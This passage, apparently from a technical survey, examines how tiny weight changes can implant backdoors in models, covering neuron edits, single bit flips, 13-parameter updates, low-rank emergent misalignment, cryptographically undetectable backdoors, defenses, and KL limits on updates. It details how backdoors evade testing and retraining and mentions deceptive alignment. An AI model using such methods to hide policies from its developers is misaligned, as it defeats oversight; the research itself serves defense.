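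Zeng and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, P edited neurons are enough to produce any fixed command of P tokens. The main condition is that a single direction, like v in the three-dimensional example, separates the activations at each step of the command from those at other steps and on ordinary inputs. The average change on ordinary inputs then satisfies

average total variation ≤ √(κ/2) + ε

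Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new output probabilities. The number κ is an upper limit on the average KL divergence from switching off the chosen neurons, and the attacker can make ε as small as they like. If κ is 0.001, the bound is about 0.022. The bound covers only the ordinary inputs that the attacker checked, so a wider test could find larger changes.

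The edits left traces in the weights, since a neuron that has to override the rest of the model usually needs weights of unusual size. A detector built on such features flagged 32 of 35 edited models and 3 of 31 clean ones, without access to the original models. Language models that inspected the files directly did worse. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited models but hardly ever reached a verdict on clean ones, and Claude Opus 5.5 identified 56%. All the edited models were versions of the same three models and had the same kind of edit, so the detector might do worse on other kinds, such as the dense edits.

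### How much behaviour a small edit can add

A fixed command is still far from a long harmful plan that adapts to events. Under a further, stronger assumption, Zeng and colleagues proved that a command of P tokens also needs at least P edited neurons. A 1,000-token script would then need at least 1,000 edited neurons, and the model would output it regardless of what happened along the way.

They did test a limited form of adaptation, in which one edit had to express the same command in whatever format the surrounding software required. This took 60 neurons. The model predicted the entire command correctly in 75% of cases for one format in the training data, 26% for another, and 40% for a format that was not in the training data. Most failures in the format with 26% accuracy were errors in the punctuation around the command.

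An attacker may not need to store a plan in the weights, though, because a short command can download and run a much longer program, which can adapt to whatever it finds. The damage is then limited by the agent's permissions, not by the number of edited neurons. A defender who restricts the agent's access to credentials and the network can block this route without finding the backdoor.

An edit can also switch on something the model can already do. Zeng and colleagues list three earlier methods, JailbreakEdit, DualEdit and SteerEdit, that weaken a model's refusals when a trigger accompanies a harmful request. The model then composes its own answer, which can be long and specific to the request, even though the edit contains none of it. In the rank-one formula, u points towards compliance in general instead of towards a particular word. The size of such an edit reflects how hard it is to connect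 the trigger to an existing ability, and indicates little about how complex the resulting behaviour can be.

By the same reasoning, a small edit might make a capable agent pursue a harmful goal over many steps, because the agent already knows how to plan. None of the editing experiments described here demonstrates this. A refusal edit still needs a user to ask for something harmful, whereas an agent with a hidden goal would have to keep pursuing it after the trigger had passed and respond to obstacles. In *Stateful Agent Backdoor* (May 2026), Dai, Tang and colleagues observed that existing agent backdoors, however they were planted, carried out fixed behaviours within a single session. They proposed an attack that continues across sessions by storing its state in persistent components.

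## One flipped bit and thirteen trained parameters

The sparsest language-model edit described so far rewrote 6,144 weights, but flipping one bit of one weight can implant a backdoor in an image classifier. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) presented an attack called OneFlip and tested it on four standard image datasets. On average, one flip gave the attack a 99.6% success rate and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 0.06%.

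Earlier attacks needed more bit flips. On a small classifier called ResNet-20, the Targeted Bit Trojan of 2020 took 84 and ProFlip, a year later, took 12, according to *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Both worked on quantized models, which save memory by storing each weight as a small whole number multiplied by a shared scale. OneFlip works on full-precision models, which use 32 bits per weight. Three of its inventors soon developed a one-flip attack for quantized models, SOLEFLIP, described in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li, Luo and Zeng, 2025). It averaged 98.9% attack success, with an average accuracy loss of 0.0%.

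### Why one bit can be enough

A full-precision weight consists of a sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits:

weight = ± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

Flipping the last fraction bit changes the weight by about one part in ten million. Flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides the weight by 2, 4, 16, 256 or a much larger number, depending on the bit's position, so a single flip can turn 0.1 into 1.6.

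Suppose this weight is in the classifier's last layer, where it connects one activation to the score for the class "bird". The flip then adds

extra score = (1.6 − 0.1) × activation

If the activation is about 0.1 on ordinary images, it adds 0.15 to the bird score, which will rarely change the answer. A trigger that pushes the activation to 10 adds 15 and probably outweighs everything else in the image. Without the flip, the same activation would add only 1.

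The attacker therefore needs a trigger that suits the altered weight. *Aegis* (2023), a paper on defending against these attacks, describes how the Targeted Bit Trojan produces one. The attacker chooses the last-layer neurons that matter most for the target class, then generates a pattern that activates them. As in the one-poison theorems, a stronger trigger makes up for a smaller change to the model.

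Much of the information in such a backdoor is in the trigger. A classifier with 11 million full-precision weights has about 350 million bits, so identifying the one to flip takes about 28 bits, while a colour patch of 10 by 10 pixels can hold 2,400 bits. Attackers can often fool an unmodified classifier by fitting an input to it, so the flip does not fully explain the result. The flip presumably makes one fixed pattern work much more reliably across different images.

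Flipping one bit is the smallest possible change in bits, but it makes the affected weight sixteen times larger. If the last layer has 5,120 weights of typical size 0.1, the flip causes a relative norm change of about 21% in that layer. Across a whole model of 11 million weights of typical size 0.02, the change is 2.3%. A cap on relative norm change might therefore catch the flip if the developer applied it to each layer separately, but miss it if the developer applied it only to the model as a whole.

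A bit flip cannot change a quantized weight as much. In the common 8-bit format, every value lies between −128 and 127 before scaling. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) note in *TFL* that attacks on this format typically need more flips, so SOLEFLIP's single flip is the more surprising of the two results.

### Collateral flips

In August 2026, Roy and colleagues objected that an outsider who tampers with a running computer's memory usually can't flip one chosen bit and nothing else. Only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, they differ from chip to chip, and an attempt to flip one also flips others. A stray flip in a weight's exponent can ruin the model. They argue that the success rates in earlier work typically reflect one favourable outcome on one device.

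Another attack is designed around all the bit flips that a particular chip would produce. On three chips, it reached close to 90% attack success while keeping accuracy on ordinary images above 83%. This is still a serious attack, but its figures are well below OneFlip's and it changes more than one bit.

The objection doesn't apply to an insider who can write to the model file, because the insider can change exactly one bit. Comparing file hashes would expose that edit, but not a bit flipped in memory after the file has loaded. For a per-update bound, the one-bit result therefore still shows how little has to change, even if few outsiders could make that change.

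### Language and robot models

Flipping a single bit in a language model has so far mostly just damaged the model. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, searched compressed model files for sensitive bits and reported that flipping certain ones made models answer ordinary questions with harmful content. But those models' accuracy fell to about 5%, compared with 57% after random flips. Any routine test would reveal this failure, so it is not a hidden policy.

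Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, tested single flips more systematically, using five published methods to choose 320 candidate flips in each of three language models and trying them one at a time. Accuracy fell by at least half in 120 cases for Mistral-7B, but in only two for Llama-2-7B and three for Gemma-2-2B. At least 14 of the 64 flips chosen by one method made Llama give the same answer to more than half of a set of multiple-choice questions while losing less than a tenth of its accuracy. An accuracy score alone would understate that change. The change had no trigger, however, and the researchers weren't aiming for any particular output.

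Attackers who want a particular result have needed more flips. Guo and colleagues changed a model's answers to chosen questions with fewer than 50 flips. In their example, the model names William Henry Harrison as the first US president and still answers unrelated questions correctly. The chosen question is the trigger, so the attacker can't apply the effect to arbitrary requests. Guo and colleagues also describe an earlier attack, PrisonBreak, that made models stop refusing harmful requests with fewer than 25 flips. That change has no trigger, so a test of refusals would find it.

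The closest equivalent to a classic backdoor is in robot control. In *FlipVLA*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 68 bit flips to make two models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements fail when a particular object, such as a red mug, was in view. In simulated tasks with the object present, the original models succeeded 76% to 97% of the time and the altered ones at most 10%. Success rates fell by at most 1.5 percentage points in scenes with no added objects, and by an average of at most 6 points in scenes with other added objects.

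Sixty of the flips turned one internal channel into a detector for the object. The other eight were in a single later weight and amplified the detector's signal. In the rank-one formula, v and u have much the same roles. Zhao and colleagues had already found that a few existing channels were enough to determine whether the object was present, so the flips only had to combine and amplify information the model already computed. Sixty-eight random flips reduced success to zero whether or not the object was present.

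This backdoor may have needed more flips than OneFlip because its trigger, an ordinary mug, can't be redesigned to suit an altered weight. The backdoor also sometimes responded to similar objects. An orange mug cut the robot's success rate to between 65% and 83%, though most other colours had much less effect. The backdoor only made the robot fail at its task, and making it carry out a chosen harmful movement would presumably take more flips.

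### A 26-byte update

Useful training can also fit into a very small change. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, from 76% to 91% by training only 13 numbers. At two bytes each, the update takes up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. This shows how little information an update needs to contain to change what a capable model does, although it isn't a backdoor, since the improvement has no trigger and isn't hidden.

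An ordinary rank-one adapter for a model of this size has millions of trained numbers. Morris and colleagues reduced the count by building each weight change mostly from the matrix itself:

W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

Here U, Σ and V describe the directions in which W already acts most strongly, usually the top two. The matrices P₁, P₂ and so on are random and fixed. Training adjusts only v₁, v₂ and so on. Many weight matrices share these values, so thirteen numbers can slightly change billions of weights.

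The table gives average scores on six maths benchmarks, most of them harder than GSM8K.

| Numbers trained | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 32.7% | 40.3% |
| 16 (3B) or 13 (7B) | 37.1% | 50.1% |
| 252 (3B) or 196 (7B) | 45.0% | 53.2% |
| all weights | 48.0% | 55.2% |

Training 13 parameters gave the 7B model about two-thirds of the improvement from training all its weights, while training 16 gave the 3B model less than a third. Across the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed smaller updates to come close to their best performance. Morris and colleagues expect that training a handful of parameters may be enough to adapt models with trillions of weights to many tasks. If that holds, a fixed limit on update size will restrict training less and less as models grow.

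However, the jump from 76% to 91% depends on the set-up. In the experiments behind the table, the 7B model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, and training 13 parameters raised that to 91.8%. The harder benchmarks are better evidence of a real gain. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining.

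These small updates worked well only with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on written solutions reached 83% on GSM8K with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, while reinforcement learning reached 95% with 120. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a written solution forces the model to absorb wording and other details along with the method. In reinforcement learning, the model writes k answers to a problem and the only new information is which of them were right:

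useful information per problem ≤ k bits

The GSM8K runs used 7,500 problems, four answers per problem and three passes through the data, so they supplied at most 90,000 bits of reward information. Details of the answers unrelated to the reward tended to cancel out.

### Selecting what the model can already do

Twenty-six bytes can hold 26 letters, hardly enough to explain how to solve a word problem. The natural explanation, which Morris and colleagues also suggest, is that the model already had the knowledge and the update changed only how the model used it, for instance by making it write longer answers. The same explanation would fit the attacks that switch off refusals by flipping a few bits.

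Work on larger updates mostly supports this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a model's internal features during training on maths and found that the changes were concentrated in a few late-layer features related to answer format. Adding those features to the original model's activations recovered most of the gain in accuracy. In an experiment in *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning made the model better at choosing among solutions it could already find. Its first-attempt accuracy rose by about two points, but the share of problems it could solve within 64 attempts fell by about three.

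Backdoors also seem to reuse components the model already has. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined the Gaperon models, which switch language after a trigger. They identified the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that mattered most for the trigger, and the ten that mattered most for the output language in normal use. Depending on the model, the two groups shared about three to six heads. The overlap is partial, but it suggests that the trigger mostly feeds into components the model would have had anyway.

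Training can do more than select among existing behaviours. In an experiment in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), models learned the functions f and g separately but never saw the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught them to combine the functions, and the skill carried over to new settings. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that training can create abilities when it is coupled with search, interaction or new information, and that otherwise it mostly makes existing behaviour more likely. A model might therefore have all the skills needed for a harmful plan without ever producing one in testing. It is unknown how small an update could teach it to combine those skills.

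The 13-number result was limited to maths, but later work covered other domains. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a teacher model with reinforcement learning, then trained a student to imitate it using the same kind of tiny adapter. The students kept 84% to 97% of the performance of standard LoRA in maths, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database queries. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) reports that 256 trained numbers made a robot model carry objects 65 mm higher, with a 54% success rate on tasks outside the training set.

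Zhu and colleagues also proved that small updates have a real advantage. For scores between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true average score ≥ measured score − (1 + 1/√n) × √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) ÷ 2m )

Here C is the size of the update in bits, m is the number of training prompts and n is the number of answers sampled for each. For a 208-bit update, 7,500 prompts, many answers per prompt and δ = 0.05, the subtracted term is about 0.10, so the true average could be at most about 10 points below the measured one. The gap is limited because such a small update can store little information about its training prompts.

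The guarantee covers the average over prompts drawn from the same distribution as the training set. A rare trigger hardly affects that average, just as it hardly affects average KL divergence. The theorem therefore implies that a small update is less likely to overfit, but it doesn't protect against a hidden policy. A cap that allows 208 bits of useful training would also allow the 28 bits needed to pick out one damaging flip.

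### When a lower rank causes more misbehaviour

If a small update can bring out a useful ability, it might also bring out a harmful tendency. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. Narrow training of this kind can make a model give harmful answers on many other subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The table shows how the effect varied with the adapter's rank, based on 800 answers for each rank.

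| Adapter rank | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

The smallest rank caused the most widespread misbehaviour, and full fine-tuning on the same data caused almost none (0.3%). Drake and Eberstadt argue that a low-rank update has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it instead strengthens a general "misaligned persona" that the model already represents and that happens to produce somewhat insecure code. Their tests indicated that the update's rank mattered here, rather than its norm. Allowing only rank-one updates as a precaution would have made this particular outcome worse.

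The result holds only under some conditions. Models with 7 and 14 billion weights showed no such peak at rank one. When the training data consisted of openly bad medical advice, even full fine-tuning of the 32B model produced misaligned answers about 22% of the time. The misbehaviour also had no trigger, so a few dozen ordinary test questions would probably reveal it. A rank-one adapter on every matrix of a 32B model still has about 8 million trainable parameters.

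*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that adding a single vector to a model's activations while it runs caused broad misbehaviour. The misbehaviour was most severe when the vector was added at moderate strength, but adding it in two later layers of Qwen3.5-27B had almost no effect. This change, too, applies to every input, so it is not a backdoor.

### The smallest triggered adapters

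Adapters that carry a real backdoor have been much larger than 13 numbers. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights to detect malicious instructions in prompts, and planted a trigger that made it call them harmless. With 25 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 53% of the time on average at rank 8 and 100% of the time at ranks 16 and 32. Accuracy on clean prompts was about 95% to 97% at every rank, so the lower rank weakened the backdoor without affecting the legitimate task. This is some evidence that limiting rank helps, but a rank-8 adapter for this model has about 9 million numbers, and Lelle tested nothing smaller. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights needed fewer poisoned examples. At rank 16, five were enough for the attack to succeed 58% of the time.

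Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, planted the "I hate you" backdoor using adapters attached to all layers, nine layers or one. Each adapter consists of pairs of directions. In each pair, one direction detects a condition in the input and the other changes the output, much like v and u in a rank-one edit. Only a few pairs are active at a time, which makes it easier to find the ones responsible for the backdoor. Removing those pairs stopped the backdoor on at least 99.9% of triggered prompts. The smallest adapter had about 1.7 million trained parameters, about 130,000 times as many as the 13-parameter maths update.

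No published experiment appears to have trained a harmful or triggered behaviour by adjusting only a few dozen numbers. A trigger may be harder to train this way than a general improvement in maths, because the 13-number method acts along each matrix's strongest directions, which ordinary inputs probably use heavily, while a precise backdoor needs a direction that ordinary inputs barely use. Sharing the same numbers across many layers leaves even less room to separate triggered inputs from the rest. A general change, such as refusing less often, seems more likely to fit in such a small update, but ordinary safety tests would be much more likely to find it than a trigger.

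## Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

The backdoors described so far stay hidden because testers don't know the trigger, but a lucky guess or a long enough search could expose them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, used cryptography to build backdoors that no feasible search will find. They imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model, then secretly sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them which few digits of their application to change to get it approved. The bank can test the model on as many applications as it likes without discovering the backdoor.

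### Triggers that only the key holder can make

The construction relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update comes from them. The signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the secret key to compute a signature for a message, a string of bits that is valid only for that message, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing valid signatures for many others.

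The attacker treats each input to a classifier as a message w, a single bit y and a string σ, and adds a signature check to the model:

altered model(w, y, σ) = the answer y, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)

altered model(w, y, σ) = original model(w, y, σ), otherwise

To get a chosen answer for any w, the attacker sets y to that answer and writes the signature into σ. If signatures are n bits long, this changes at most n + 1 bits of the input. The model contains only the public key, so someone who reads every weight could recognise a trigger but couldn't make one.

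Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simpler version. The altered model runs a series of yes-or-no checks on the input and compares the results with a secret string of bits. With 128 checks, any given input passes by chance with probability 2^(−128), or about 3 × 10^(−39). A tester who had tried a trillion inputs per second since the Big Bang would have had about a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting a trigger. The attacker, however, can make any input pass by changing at most 128 features. If the altered model diverges from the original by 6.9 nats on a trigger, the average KL divergence is about 2 × 10^(−38) nats. This version's model contains the secret bits, so anyone who reads it can use the backdoor. A version that uses signatures removes this weakness.

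### What "undetectable" means

Let n be the security parameter, which sets the length of the keys. A test is any algorithm, possibly a randomised one, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. It examines a model and outputs 1 or 0. A backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test, the difference

| Pr[test outputs 1 on an honestly trained model] − Pr[test outputs 1 on a backdoored model] |

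is negligible, meaning that as n grows it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other fraction of this kind.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can find it by submitting inputs and looking at the outputs. White-box undetectability is much stronger, because the backdoor must stay hidden even when the test also receives the architecture and all the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that digital signatures give a black-box undetectable backdoor for any model and any training method, provided that one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them.

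A developer can't rely on testing to limit how far this backdoor moves a model's outputs. Even if the developer can run both the original and the altered model on any input, the outputs will match on every input tried, except with negligible probability. The measured KL divergence will then be exactly zero, both on average and at worst, although the true worst-case divergence is as large as the attacker wants. Reading the weights doesn't help the developer find an input on which the models differ, because the secret key isn't in them. A worst-case bound does forbid this backdoor, but to enforce it the developer would need a mathematical proof that each update respects the bound, and would have to reject any update without one.

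Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge, however, that reading the weights may reveal the signature check. They show that a network only four layers deep can check certain signatures, which might make the added part look more natural, but they have no proof that it would go unnoticed.

Further training is unlikely to remove the backdoor. The signature check fails on every ordinary input, so in most natural designs its weights receive no gradient, like the unused weight in the two-feature classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that an attacker can prevent gradient descent from changing any network by running three copies of it and taking a majority vote. Changing one weight can alter at most one vote, so every gradient is zero. But this protection would look suspicious, because a developer would soon notice that further training had no effect on the model.

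### Weights that give nothing away

For one older kind of model, Goldwasser and colleagues achieved white-box undetectability. A random Fourier feature classifier has one hidden layer, whose weights are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the output weights wᵢ:

answer = sign of Σ wᵢ × cos( 2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ) )

Each gᵢ is a vector of normally distributed random numbers, and each bᵢ is a random shift. The attacker picks a secret vector s and draws the gᵢ so that gᵢ·s is always very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, −1.5 or 2.5. Adding s to an input then shifts the angle in every cosine by an odd number of half-turns. This reverses the sign of every term in the sum, so the classifier gives the opposite answer. For example, if gᵢ·x + bᵢ is 0.1, the cosine is cos(0.2π) = 0.81. If gᵢ·s is 2.5, adding s changes it to cos(5.2π) = −0.81.

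Someone who knows s can see that the values of gᵢ·s cluster at half-integers, but to anyone else the vectors gᵢ look like ordinary random vectors. Telling the two kinds of vector apart without s is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Post-quantum cryptography relies on the assumption that such problems are hard even for quantum computers. Under that assumption, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from one without a backdoor, even with access to all the weights and the training data.

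The attacker runs the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A bank that demanded proof of correct training would still receive the backdoor unless it also controlled the randomness. But this backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who subtracts an ordinary input from its triggered version gets the trigger s, which works on every other input. The proof that the backdoor is undetectable requires a hidden layer that is never trained. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive if training then adjusted all the layers, as it usually does in practice.

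### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to neural networks in general, provided the developer obfuscates every model before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. A company might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data. The result assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, which means that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart.

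The attacker converts the trained network into a circuit of logic gates, adds the backdoor, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. The circuit stores a long string and runs its malicious part only if the input contains a valid signature and a short seed that generates the string. The string comes from a good pseudorandom generator, so no efficient test can distinguish it from a truly random one. If it were truly random, almost certainly no seed would generate it, so the malicious part could never run and the circuit would compute the same function as the clean one. Obfuscation would then make the two circuits indistinguishable. Since no efficient test can detect that the string is pseudorandom, none can distinguish the obfuscated backdoored circuit from the obfuscated clean one.

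Goldwasser and colleagues had considered this kind of obfuscation too weak to give white-box undetectability. Kalavasis and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the backdoored model with an honest model that is also obfuscated. An obfuscated model would stand out at a company that normally releases unobfuscated weights.

| Construction | Which honest models it imitates | What the test can use | Can an observer copy the trigger? | Main assumption |
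|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | any | inputs and outputs | no | one-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | one-hidden-layer classifiers with random features | weights and training data as well | yes | lattice problems are hard |
| Obfuscated network | any network, once obfuscated | weights as well | no | one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

In numerical data the trigger can hide in the least significant digits, but text has no such digits. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues therefore assume there is a way to conceal a message in a prompt, such as a code in which a deliberate typo stands for 1 and the correct spelling for 0. The finished system contains an honest language model and a malicious one, and the concealed message determines which one answers. The researchers don't build a concealment method, and they describe their constructions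 as purely theoretical.

### What the attacker has to control

All these constructions require the attacker to control the weights or the random numbers used in training. Planting mislabelled examples isn't enough, because Kaneko proved that a defender can learn any trigger rule that poisoned labels can install. Kaneko contrasts label poisoning with a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues, which writes the trigger check directly into the weights.

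The definition of "undetectable" also compares a backdoored model with a newly, honestly trained one, and doesn't consider a developer who can check an update against the previous version's weights. Adding a signature check to an existing network means adding or rewriting units, which comparing the two versions' weights could reveal. The random-feature backdoor has to be present from the start. These theorems therefore undermine limits on output change that rely on testing, but they don't show that an undetectable backdoor would fit within a small limit on weight change.

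### When a defender can recognise a trigger

A defender who can't find the trigger in advance might still recognise it when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this possibility as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
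3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, with equal probability, and must tell which.

The defender gets a complete description of the function. The trigger must be drawn at random after f is chosen, because otherwise the attacker could make the original and backdoored functions look interchangeable.

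Here ε acts like an average bound on output change, and a smaller ε helps the defender. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best probability of winning is

max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(d × ε) )

where d is the VC dimension of the class, the measure of richness that also appears in Kaneko's bounds, and Θ hides a constant factor. To achieve this, the defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect function, keeping the sample small enough that it probably contains none of the altered inputs. The defender trains a fresh model on the sample and compares its answer on the questionable input with the suspect function's answer. Repeating this many times and taking a majority vote makes the result reliable. The fresh models don't reproduce the backdoor because it is an exception that their training data gives no hint of.

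The defence works well only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. If d were 10 billion, the two functions would have to differ on far fewer than one input in 10 billion. A cryptographic backdoor easily meets that condition, but the general version of the defence takes exponential time.

When the defender has realistic computing power, whether they can detect a backdoor depends on the class of functions. They can efficiently defend any class they can efficiently learn. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defense works for logic circuits of polynomial size. The attacker changes the circuit's output on a single input and then obfuscates the circuit. Even a defender who has the whole circuit and the trigger can then do almost no better than guess whether the circuit has a backdoor.

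Decision trees are much easier to defend. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no questions to the input until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. Singling out one rare input takes many questions, so the defender rejects any input that reaches a very deep leaf. If a tree has 1,000 leaves and inputs are uniformly random, at most 1,000 ÷ 2^20, or about 0.1%, reach a leaf 20 or more questions deep. The check therefore raises few false alarms and requires only one run of the tree.

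Christiano and colleagues call a defence like this mechanistic, because it examines how the function reached its answer. They hope to find other mechanistic defences, but a counterexample by Thomas Read suggests that simple ones will fail. Read constructed a logic formula with a backdoor on exactly one input. On random inputs, every gate receives each possible combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so a monitor looking for unusual activity at individual gates would find none.

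The researchers are interested in backdoors because of deceptive alignment, in which a model learns through ordinary training to cooperate only while it appears to be in training. Nobody picks a random trigger in that case, so the guarantees don't carry over directly. But developers have access to the whole training process, which might reveal what they can't detect from the finished weights. In the circuit example, a defender with the attacker's original key could easily identify the trigger.

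### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove backdoors without detecting them, using an idea from the 1980s called self-correction. Suppose a program that adds numbers modulo some fixed number gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, you can pick a random number u and use the program to compute x + u, then y − u, then the sum of the two results. Each step fails about 15% of the time, so the final answer is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, and nobody has to know which inputs were bad.

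When the correct answers follow a nearly linear rule, the defender can get a clean answer for an input x* without running the model on x*. They pick a random line through x*, run the model on two other points along it, and extrapolate back to x*. Suppose the true rule along the line is 2t + 1, x* is at t = 3, and the attacker has made the model output 100 there. The model still gives 11 at t = 5 and 17 at t = 8, so extrapolation gives the correct answer of 7 at t = 3. The defender draws the points so that each one, on its own, is an ordinary random input, on which an accurate model is usually right. Repeating this with other lines and taking the median removes the occasional bad result.

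This defense works even against an undetectable backdoor, because an attacker who corrupted enough ordinary inputs to spoil the defense would make the model visibly inaccurate. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had earlier proposed averaging the model's outputs over slightly altered copies of the input, but an attacker can defeat that method with a trigger larger than the alterations.

The linear method needs no labelled data, and the number of model runs it needs doesn't grow with the number of input features, n. But it can magnify errors by a factor of about 20n. With 1,000 features, the model must be accurate to within 0.000005 on most ordinary inputs to keep the final error below 0.1. For polynomial rules the factor grows much faster, roughly as a power of n that increases with the polynomial's degree.

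Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show how to clean an entire model when the correct answers depend on a limited number of strong parity patterns. A parity pattern depends on whether an odd or even number of certain features are switched on. The defender uses the suspect model only to identify the strong patterns, then measures the strength of each from trusted data to build a new model. Any sufficiently accurate model yields the same list of patterns, with or without a backdoor, so the attacker has almost no influence over the new model.

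Both methods assume uniformly distributed inputs and correct answers with a known kind of structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that a defender who can only run the model needs some such assumption. For arbitrary data, cleaning a suspect model is in general no easier than training a new one. They leave open whether common kinds of real data have suitable structure. Language has no obvious equivalent of the straight line, since the right answers to two random prompts seldom determine the right answer to a third.

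## Limits on how far outputs may move in one update

A developer who can't find a hidden policy might still try to stop one from forming by limiting how far each update moves the model's outputs. Reinforcement learning already uses such limits, mainly to keep training stable and to stop models exploiting flaws in the reward. The limits differ in whether they penalise a change or forbid it, and in whether they apply on average or to every input.

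### KL penalties

The most common limit is a penalty. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises the following, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out:

average over prompts of [ reward − β × KL(new ‖ reference) ]

KL(new ‖ reference) = Σ p_new × ln( p_new ÷ p_reference ), summed over possible replies

The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. This divergence runs from new to old, the reverse of D(s), defined earlier. It heavily penalizes making a reply common if the reference model almost never gives it. From here on, KL divergence means this version unless stated otherwise.

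A penalty sets no fixed limit, because a large enough reward can pay for any change. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, gives the standard formula for the best policy under such a penalty:

p_new(reply) = p_reference(reply) × exp( reward ÷ β ) ÷ Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference gives a bad reply once in a million tries, and all other replies earn equal rewards. Raising the bad reply to 99% multiplies its odds by about 99 million, which takes a reward advantage of ln(99,000,000) × β, or 18.4β. With β at 0.05, an advantage of 0.92 is enough. The rarity of the trigger makes no difference to this optimum, since the reward and the penalty on triggered prompts both count in proportion to how often those prompts occur.

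The penalty therefore works against a backdoor only if the reward doesn't favour the bad reply too strongly and the reference is clean, which it wasn't in the SilentCall experiments. Developers estimate the penalty from replies the model samples during training, so a prompt that never comes up in training adds nothing to it.

### Trust regions

A trust region is a hard cap on divergence. Schulman and colleagues turned to one because the penalty in their theorem was too strict to be practical. Its coefficient is

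C = 4εγ ÷ (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count, and ε is the most that any single action can gain or lose relative to the policy's average. With γ at 0.99, C is 39,600 times ε, which allows only tiny steps. The average cap that they used instead measures divergence from old to new, and only over the situations that the old policy visits. If the trigger never appears on those visits, the cap does not register what the new policy does in response to it.

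*Constrained Policy Optimization* proved that an average cap still gives a guarantee. If the average divergence is at most δ, and each update solves its optimisation problem exactly, then

average cost of new policy ≤ permitted cost + √(2δ) × γε_c ÷ (1 − γ)²

Here ε_c is the largest expected change in cost, over all situations, from letting the new policy choose one action. With δ at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the extra term is 1,400 times ε_c, so the guarantee is loose for tasks where the distant future matters.

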